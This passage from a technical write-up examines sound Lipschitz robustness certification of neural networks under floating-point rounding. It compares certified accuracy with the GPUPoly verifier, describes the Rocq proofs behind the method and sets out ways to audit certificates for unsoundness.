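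Both modes are sound if the float64 run produces only finite values. Neither gives a useful certificate for the biased example, because the last layer's allowance still has to cover a hidden value of about four million.

### What soundness costs in certified accuracy

Murray tested six networks in float32: the three image classifiers from the earlier experiments, two classifiers of handwritten characters from the EMNIST dataset (ByClass with 62 classes and Balanced with 47), and HIGGS-1024, a network for particle-physics data with hidden layers of 1,024 neurons.

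| Model | Radius | VRA, real arithmetic | VRA, standard mode | VRA, Measured-Radii mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS-1024 | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

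On CIFAR-10, the standard mode loses more than half the VRA, and Measured-Radii recovers a little over half of that loss. The other models lose less than four points of VRA in the standard mode and at most 1.2 in the Measured-Radii mode. In float64, every mode certifies the same inputs as the real-arithmetic test.

On a laptop processor, certification took 2 to 8 milliseconds per input in the standard mode and 5 to 16 in the Measured-Radii mode, excluding the norm computation.

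### Why CIFAR-10 loses so much

Murray attributes the difference between the CIFAR-10 and EMNIST-ByClass results to the ratio $r_0/\varepsilon$, the length of the input divided by the radius. A longer input produces larger numbers to round, so the allowance grows with $r_0$, while the real-arithmetic threshold $L\varepsilon$ grows only with $\varepsilon$. Network size does not explain the CIFAR-10 result, because the EMNIST-ByClass network has the same hidden layers and loses less than one point.

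| Model | $r_0/\varepsilon$ | Mean rounding allowance / mean Lε |
|---|---|---|
| EMNIST-ByClass | 35 | 0.08 |
| HIGGS with hidden layers of 512 neurons | 52 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 207 | 1.09 |

On CIFAR-10, the test therefore requires about twice as large a margin on average as the real-arithmetic test. The images are longer vectors than those in EMNIST-ByClass ($r_0$ is 29.2, against 10.6), and the radius is less than half as large.

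The recursion gives a simple lower bound that makes this dependence explicit. The norm of |W| is never below the norm of W, so each layer multiplies $D + r$ by at least $(1+u)^{n+1}\|W\|$. Carrying this through to the output gives

$$E_{\text{ball}} \ge \gamma_T \, L\,(\|x\| + \varepsilon),$$

where T is the sum of n + 1 over all layers. For small $Tu$, the two allowances together are therefore at least about $2Tu\,r_0/\varepsilon$ times Lε.

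In the formula, input size is a second cause of the difference. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and an EMNIST image has 784, so the first layers differ even though the hidden layers match. T is 4,617 for CIFAR-10 and 2,329 for EMNIST-ByClass, a factor of about two. Multiplying this by the sixfold difference in $r_0/\varepsilon$ gives a predicted relative allowance about 12 times larger on CIFAR-10. The measured factor is about 14.

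Width matters for the same reason. When Murray widened the HIGGS network from 128 to 1,024 neurons per layer, the loss in certified inputs rose from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points. The Measured-Radii mode kept the loss to at most 1.4 points.

### Why nothing passes at float16

For float16, u is 2⁻¹¹, about 8,000 times larger than for float32. The MNIST model has T = 1,817, which makes $\gamma_T$ about 1.43. This model has no biases, so all its scores are zero at the zero input and no exact margin can exceed L‖x‖. The allowance over the ball is at least 1.43 times L‖x‖, so no input can pass the standard test at any radius.

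Murray also found that the measured modes certified nothing at float16. The program rejects any layer where n times u is at least 1, because the bounds there are useless. This rules out the CIFAR-10 model, whose first layer has nu = 1.5. In bfloat16, which LipNeXt used for training, the rule would exclude every layer with 256 or more inputs.

These results apply to a network that rounds every intermediate sum to float16. Much hardware instead multiplies float16 numbers and adds the products in float32. With standard float32 additions and one final rounding to float16, the relative error bound for 784 terms would be about 0.0005 instead of 0.47. Murray leaves this case to future work.

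### Comparison with GPUPoly

GPUPoly is part of ERAN, which Murray describes as the only other public verifier that accounts for the network's rounding and has handled networks of this size. Müller, Serre and colleagues designed GPUPoly to compute DeepPoly's linear bounds on graphics processors (*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, 2020). To account for rounding, it replaces the coefficients of these bounds with intervals and rounds their endpoints outwards. It also widens each term of a sum to the next representable number. Müller and colleagues report that this doubles the memory requirement and more than doubles the number of operations.

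The comparison is imperfect because GPUPoly, like DeepPoly in the earlier comparison, has to cover only a box inside the Euclidean ball. The box limits the change to each pixel value separately (the ℓ∞ norm), and Murray set that limit to the Euclidean radius divided by the square root of the number of inputs. On CIFAR-10 the limit is 0.00254, less than one step on the 8-bit scale, so the only 8-bit image inside the box is the original.

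GPUPoly's own float32 configuration also runs its analysis in float32, and the rounding in that analysis makes most of its bounds useless. Murray therefore modified the float64 analysis to allow for float32 rounding in the network's multiplications. The modified version doesn't fully allow for rounding in the additions or the input, so it is not a sound float32 verifier. Its results are more favourable to GPUPoly than a sound version's would be.

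| Model | Murray, Measured-Radii | Modified GPUPoly | GPUPoly's own float32 mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.31% | 96.73% | 90.46% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.08% | 17.49% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.52% | 3.00% | 0.02% |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 75.01% | 52.13% | 0.00% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 70.06% | 0.69% | 0.00% |

The networks' training favours Lipschitz certification, so it is fairer to compare each tool with its own VRA in real arithmetic. Murray's certifier keeps at least 98.3% of its VRA on four models and 76.6% on CIFAR-10. Modified GPUPoly keeps 99.6% on MNIST, but only 7.3% on CIFAR-10 and 1.3% on EMNIST-Balanced. On CIFAR-10, DeepPoly's bounds certify more images than the Lipschitz bound in real arithmetic, but fewer once rounding is taken into account.

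Murray attributes the difference to where each method adds its allowance for rounding. GPUPoly widens every product in its analysis, and the widening compounds through the width and depth of the network. The Lipschitz certifier adds one allowance to each margin, and that allowance grows only with the layer norms.

Modified GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds per input on an Nvidia A10 graphics processor, while Murray's certifier took at most 16 on the laptop. The gap may depend partly on hardware and settings. Müller and colleagues reported a median of 9 milliseconds on an Nvidia V100 for a fully connected MNIST network with 3,010 neurons, which is larger than Murray's.

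GPUPoly's claim to cover every order of summation is also doubtful. It widens its interval bounds following a method by Miné, and Szász and colleagues prove that bounds widened this way can miss results from other summation orders.

### What the proof covers and what users must trust

Murray proved every numbered result in the main paper in Rocq, including the overflow checks, the recursion, the certificate and both measured modes. The proofs build on LAProof, which *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes as a library of accuracy proofs for linear algebra programs. LAProof already contained error bounds for dot products and matrix–vector products that account for underflow. The formal proof fixes one order of summation, so extending it to other orders relies on the standard textbook result.

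Ten axioms describe the spectral norm. One states that the norm exists, and the others give its properties, such as the triangle inequality. The proofs also use up to six axioms from Rocq's standard library. All of these axioms are standard, so an error in a definition or theorem statement is more likely than a false axiom.

The program that issues certificates is about 2,000 lines of Python, and no proof connects it to the Rocq theorems. Its real-arithmetic part reproduces the Dafny certifier's results, but there was no verified program to compare the rounding allowances with, so users have to rely on Murray's audit and the rejected counterexamples for those. A bug like those in GloRo could still make this program unsound. One way to close such a gap is to prove the running code correct, as the LAProof project did for a sparse matrix–vector product in C.

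Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT throughout the research to help develop the main ideas and write the Rocq proofs, the Python certifier, the experiments and the paper. Murray directed and reviewed the work, and audited the formal definitions, axioms and main theorem statements. Rocq checks every proof step, whoever wrote it, and the audit covers the part of the theorems that Rocq cannot check. The Python code has no such checker, so it could still contain mistakes that Murray missed.

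### Hardware that replaces tiny numbers with zero

The main theorem assumes gradual underflow, in which numbers close to zero lose digits before they become zero. TensorFlow instead flushes them straight to zero in float32 and float64, with no supported way to turn this off, so Murray ran the experiments in NumPy.

The theory needs only larger underflow terms to cover flushing. Let λ be the smallest positive number that the format stores with full precision, about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ for float32. Flushing a result changes it by less than λ, so λ replaces the much smaller underflow term for each multiplication. Each addition now needs a λ term too, although additions cause no underflow error under gradual underflow. The machine may also flush tiny input values, so the recursion starts from $D_0 = \lambda\sqrt{n_1}$ instead of zero, where $n_1$ is the number of inputs. For CIFAR-10, $D_0$ is less than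 10⁻³⁶.

A certificate with these larger terms is sound whether or not the machine flushes, provided no weight or bias is small enough for the machine to flush. The extra allowance is far too small to affect the results at float32. However, Murray proved this extension only on paper, so the Rocq theorem does not cover a GloRo model that runs in TensorFlow.

### Arithmetic and layers outside the theory

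Szász and colleagues expect that any verifier for deployed networks will need strong assumptions about the machine. Murray's method assumes that every operation rounds in the standard way in a known format, but modern accelerators often violate this assumption. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026) warns that recent Nvidia processors can use TF32, a mode that keeps only the first 10 bits after the leading digit of each float32 input. Dropping the remaining bits can change an input by almost one part in 1,000, about 16,000 times as much as float32 rounding. PyTorch turns TF32 on by default for convolutions but not for matrix multiplications. A certificate that assumes float32 rounding would not apply to a network that uses TF32.

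Manufacturers do not publish the exact arithmetic of their matrix units, so a certifier cannot simply adopt the right error model. In *MMA-Sim*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) reconstructed this arithmetic by testing ten generations of Nvidia and AMD hardware. They found that some units add several products together before rounding to a standard number format, and that precision and rounding rules vary between generations. Their simulator matched the hardware on more than a million random sets of inputs per instruction. The simulator could form the basis of a sound error model, although agreement on random inputs does not prove agreement on all inputs.

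*Deterministic and Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Mixed-Precision Arithmetic* (2024) notes that worst-case bounds greatly overestimate the error in large low-precision computations, and that probabilistic analysis gives better estimates. But these estimates treat rounding errors as random, and an attacker who chooses the weights or the input can make the errors far from random.

Kernels that fuse several operations can also round at different points than the theory assumes. Verifying the network as a program is one way to capture such details. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) specifies networks in C because common exchange formats leave out too much of the implementation. Murray notes that the paper's benchmark networks have at most 170,000 parameters, fewer than the smallest network in Murray's own tests, and that existing program verifiers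 solve few of the benchmark instances.

Some extensions need less new theory. Zero-padded convolutions are linear maps, so the existing theorems probably cover them if the certifier has sound norm bounds. A residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, needs another rounding term for that addition. Batch normalisation also needs a rounding term when the network computes it as a separate step.

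Smooth activation functions such as tanh need a term for the rounding error in computing the function itself. *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference* (El arar, Filip and colleagues, 2025) includes such a term in its analysis of a network's rounding errors. Its bounds assume that no overflow occurs and apply to a single input, so a certifier would still have to extend them to the whole ball.

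## How to detect an unsound certificate

Most certifiers have no machine-checked proof of their code, and even a certifier with such a proof can rely on assumptions that don't hold in a particular deployment. Anyone who receives a model with its certificates can still test the certificates. Most of these tests can only find faults, but computing a proven upper bound on the Lipschitz constant can also confirm that the constant used in the certificates is large enough.

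### Attacks inside the certified radius

The most direct test is to search the certified ball for an input that the network puts in a different class. A confirmed counterexample refutes the certificate, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the certificate is sound. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to misclassify points chosen in advance. They then attacked each network with 1,000 random restarts of 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack, a suite of attacks. They kept the 206 planted counterexamples that lay in regions where no attack had succeeded. On two of the networks, these points were on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network classified correctly, so the misclassified regions were probably tiny.

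In Murray's audit of the CIFAR-10 model, attacks found no counterexample to any certificate. A standard gradient attack changed the prediction for 3,148 of the 10,000 test images, and two attacks from AutoAttack changed it for those and 194 more, or 33.4% in total. The real-arithmetic certifier had accepted none of these images. It accepts 46.12% of the test set, and the remaining 20.5% are undecided because they were neither certified nor successfully attacked.

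At most 66.6% of the predictions can be robust, so a higher certified share would expose a fault. But a faulty certifier could accept all 2,046 undecided images without contradicting the attacks. On the MNIST model, the certified share is only 1.72 percentage points below the share that survived attack, so a faulty certifier could accept at most 172 more images without failing this test. Comparing the results image by image is stricter, because it also catches a certifier that stays below the limit but accepts an image that an attack has broken.

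An audit can also miss unsound certificates because it attacks too few images. On the MNIST model with the large biases, Murray refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates. A random sample of 100 certified images would have a 78% chance of missing all 24, and a sample of 1,000 would have a 7% chance.

Two certificates can also contradict each other without any attack. Suppose a certifier gives inputs x and y the radii $r_x$ and $r_y$, and the network puts them in different classes. If

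$$\|x-y\| \le r_x + r_y,$$

the two balls share a point, which can't belong to both classes, so at least one certificate is false. In the small example network, (1, 0.2) belongs to the first class and (0.2, 2) to the second, and they are 1.97 apart. If power iteration returned 1 for the first layer's norm instead of 2, the claimed radii would be 1.27 and 1.13. Neither ball contains the other input, but the radii add up to 2.40, which exposes the error. The correct constant gives radii of 0.64 and 0.57, which are consistent.

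### Confirming a counterexample

An attack computes in floating point, so it may return a point slightly outside the ball. Murray ran the CIFAR-10 attacks at a radius smaller by one part in 100,000 to leave room for this. For the counterexamples to the verified certifier, Murray converted both points to the number format of the deployed network and then made three checks:

- The distance must be within the radius. Every finite floating-point number is an exact fraction, so a program can compute the squared distance exactly and compare it with ε². Comparing squares avoids a square root, which would need rounding.
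- The deployed network must put the two points in different classes.
- The original point must pass the certifier's own margin test at that radius, with the exact constants that the certifier stored.

The radius has to be the exact number that the certifier used. The float32 number nearest to 0.3 is about 0.300000012, so a point can lie inside the ball with that radius but outside the ball of radius 0.3.

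The class check has to be run on the deployed network because another copy may have a slightly different decision boundary. Murray's search for rounding counterexamples first found a point where a TensorFlow copy changed class. If the deployed network did not change class at that point, the search continued along the same line until the deployed network did. Szász and colleagues define robustness as a condition on every output that can occur, so if the output varies between runs, a single run with a different class refutes the certificate.

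Evaluating the network at both points in exact fractions can then show the cause. If the exact margin exceeds Lε at x but is negative at x′, it has fallen by more than L times the distance between them, so L is too small. For example, the small network's margin falls from 1.8 at (1, 0.2) to −0.2 at (0.2, 0.6), a distance of 0.894. This slope of 2.24 proves that a constant of 1.41 is too small. If the class changes only in floating point, the network's rounding is the likely cause.

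### Recomputing the constant

A steep slope can disprove a constant even if the class never changes, so an auditor can test the constant directly. For a layer with matrix M and a claimed norm bound s, there are three possible results:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| s is at least as large as a proven upper bound | s is valid |
| Some vector v has ‖Mv‖ > s‖v‖ | s is too small |
| Neither | Undecided, because the upper bound may be loose |

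Power iteration is useful here because each vector it produces is a candidate for v. In the toy network that exposed GloRo's normalisation bug, the first layer multiplies its single input by 10⁻⁵, so v = 1 is enough to show that the code's estimate of 9.43 × 10⁻⁶ is too low.

The constants should be compared layer by layer, because an overestimate in one layer can hide an underestimate in another when only their products are compared. Comparing the shares of images certified is an even weaker check, because a wrong constant changes the result for only some images. Murray reports that the *gloro* package's own VRA estimates agreed with the sound figures to one decimal place on two models, at 62.7% and 75.4%. This suggests that the package's constants were close for those models, but individual layers could still have been wrong.

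The second computation should share as little as possible with the first. Murray's bounds and those of Tobler and colleagues agree very closely, but both programs use Gram iteration and the same square-root method, so a mistake in the shared mathematics could affect both. Rump's test, which uses Cholesky factorisation to prove a guessed bound, would be a more independent check.

Two correct computations can also agree on the norm of the wrong matrix. For a convolution, the auditor can catch this error by running the actual layer without its bias and measuring how much it increases an image's norm. For example, a 3 × 3 kernel of nine ones has a reshaped matrix with norm 3, but with zero padding the layer multiplies the norm of a uniform 32 × 32 image by 8.7. One forward pass therefore shows that the layer's norm is greater than 3. The same measurement on the whole pipeline, from raw pixels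 to scores, can reveal that the certificate doesn't account for input scaling.

### Changes that should not affect the result

Some changes to a model do not affect its robustness, so if they change a certifier's output, the certifier is worth checking. The last column of the table lists the published flaws that each test would have caught. These entries are inferred from the flaws themselves.

| Test | Correct behaviour | Flaw it would have caught |
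|---|---|---|
| Divide one ReLU layer by 2¹⁷ and multiply the next layer by 2¹⁷ | The constants stay the same | GloRo's normalisation bug |
| Run power iteration for more steps | The estimate never falls | GloRo's normalisation bug |
| Draw a new starting vector | The estimates agree closely | A start nearly perpendicular to the top direction |
| Multiply the output layer by 2⁻¹²⁶ | The constants shrink by the same factor | GloRo's underflow to zero |
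| Submit scores that tie for first place | The certifier refuses at every positive radius | GloRo's masking of tied classes |

The scaling factors have to be extreme. Dividing a layer of norm 1 by 2¹⁰ would not have revealed GloRo's normalisation bug, because the bug only affects layers with even smaller norms.

A sound certifier can also fail a scaling test. The Dafny certifier's constants become looser when weights are tiny because its square-root method stops at an absolute tolerance. This doesn't produce false certificates. If the constant falls after rescaling, the auditor should look for a vector or a pair of inputs that shows that the lower value is too small.

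Another check is to run more steps. In exact arithmetic, this never lowers a power iteration estimate or raises a Gram iteration bound. If power iteration's lower bound is clearly larger than Gram iteration's upper bound, at least one of the programs is wrong. If power iteration gives similar estimates from several random starts, a large underestimate is unlikely, but this doesn't prove an upper bound.

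To test how a certifier handles ties, an auditor can submit an all-zero input to a network without biases, or pass score vectors directly to the comparison routine. Useful cases include (2, 2, 0.5), two scores that differ only in their last digit, and scores so small that their squares underflow to zero.

The same set should also include invalid numbers. Floating-point arithmetic uses the value NaN ("not a number") for results such as infinity minus infinity, and every ordering comparison with NaN is false. A routine that rejects an input when Lε ≥ margin would accept a NaN margin, while one that accepts only when margin > Lε would reject it. The Dafny code uses the first form, which is safe there because its exact fractions have no NaN. A float32 translation would need a NaN check.

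None of these tests would detect a certifier that underestimates every Lipschitz constant by 10%, because its results would still be consistent. They would also miss the models with large biases, whose Lipschitz constants are correct. To check those models, the auditor can run the network in float32 and float64 and look for large differences between the scores.

### Benchmarks with known answers

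In many ordinary benchmark cases, one verifier reports a proof and no other tool can find a counterexample, so nobody knows whether the proof is correct. Zhou and colleagues planted counterexamples to remove this uncertainty. Their training penalised the network for classifying the chosen points correctly, while adversarial training made it robust around them. They also included ordinary inputs so that developers could not assume every "verified" answer was wrong.

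The 26-network benchmark exposed bugs in three well-known verifiers. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, falsely verified some of the same networks with average pooling. Both used the auto_LiRPA library, which treated every pooling window as moving by its own width and gave wrong bounds for windows that moved by a different amount. Their agreement was therefore not evidence of soundness. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of the third verifier, Marabou, falsely verified at least 90% of the planted cases on two transformer networks, and the cause is still unknown.

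The annual competition for neural network verifiers now includes benchmarks whose correct answers are known in advance. SoundnessBench, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), contains only cases with counterexamples, so a "verified" answer probably means a bug. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes another benchmark built from 100 logic formulas, half satisfiable and half not.

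The 2026 rules give 10 points for a correct answer and take away 150 for an incorrect one. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. At these rates, an unproved "verified" answer gains points on average if the chance of a penalty is below 1 in 16. The organisers counted 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT and one for the winner, α,β-CROWN. These totals include missing counterexamples, so they do not measure false proofs alone.

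The organisers also tightened the rules for counterexamples. The input must satisfy the original constraints exactly, because a tolerance would enlarge the input region and could make a correct proof look wrong. A fixed version of ONNX Runtime then computes the output. If that output meets the conditions for a violation only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earns its points, but the organisers do not use the result to penalise another tool's proof.

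Zhou and colleagues' benchmarks are of limited use for testing Lipschitz certifiers. Their perturbations fill a box in which each coordinate may change by up to ε, and the planted counterexamples lie near its corners. For a network with 10 inputs and ε = 0.2, the counterexamples are at least 0.62 from the original input in Euclidean distance. The certifier therefore has to be tested at a radius of 0.2√10, about 0.632, which covers the whole box. Even then, passing would mean little. The networks were not trained to have small Lipschitz constants, so a certifier would probably reject them all, even if it used a constant several times too small.

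A network whose product bound is exact makes a more sensitive test. In one example, the first layer has rows (1.2, 1.6) and (−0.8, 0.6), which give it a norm of exactly 2, and is followed by ReLU. The first score is the first hidden value, and the second score is fixed at 1. At the input (0.44, 0.92), the scores are 2 and 1, and the true robust radius is 0.5. Any certificate above 0.5 is false, so the auditor can detect even a slight underestimate of the norm.

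### Valid certificates for wrong predictions

An auditor must compare the class at x′ with the network's prediction at x, not with the correct label. On CIFAR-10, the real-arithmetic certifier accepts 1,017 images that the network misclassifies, and an auditor who used the correct labels would count all of these certificates as false.

An attacker can deliberately produce such certificates, known as spoofed certificates, by moving an input beyond its certified radius until it lies well inside the wrong class. In the small network, moving (1, 0.2) to (0.2, 2) changes the prediction to the second class, and a sound certifier gives the new input a radius of 0.57. If the image still shows the same object, the prediction is wrong but the certificate is valid.

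A large certified radius is not evidence that a prediction is correct or that nobody has altered the input. The certifier measures distance only from the input it receives and has no access to the original, so a better norm bound cannot remove this limitation.

### What to publish with a certificate

Most of these tests need information that papers often leave out. A publisher should release the exact weights along with the following details.

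| Subject | Details to report |
|---|---|
| Norms | Algorithm, number of steps, starting vector or seed, and the bound for each layer |
| Convolutions | Stride, type of padding, and the image size used to compute the norm |
| Inputs | Every preprocessing step, and the units of the radius |
| Number formats | Formats of the stored weights, the certifier and the deployed network |
| Execution | Hardware, software versions, and settings that affect rounding or underflow |
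| Results | For each test input, the scores, the predicted class and whether the certifier accepted it |

If a method forces each layer to have norm at most 1, the publisher should also report the measured deviation of the final weights from that constraint. A radius can be misread if its units aren't given. For example, Murray's radius of 0.1 for the particle-physics model applies to standardised features, not the original measurements.

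"Float32" alone does not describe how a network runs, so Murray tested whether the program that ran the models followed the rounding rules in the proof. Szász and colleagues define the environment a network runs in to include the order of operations, the hardware, and software optimisations. If a user moves the model to another processor or library, the Lipschitz constants remain valid, but the allowance for rounding may not. The publisher should therefore state which environments the certificate covers.
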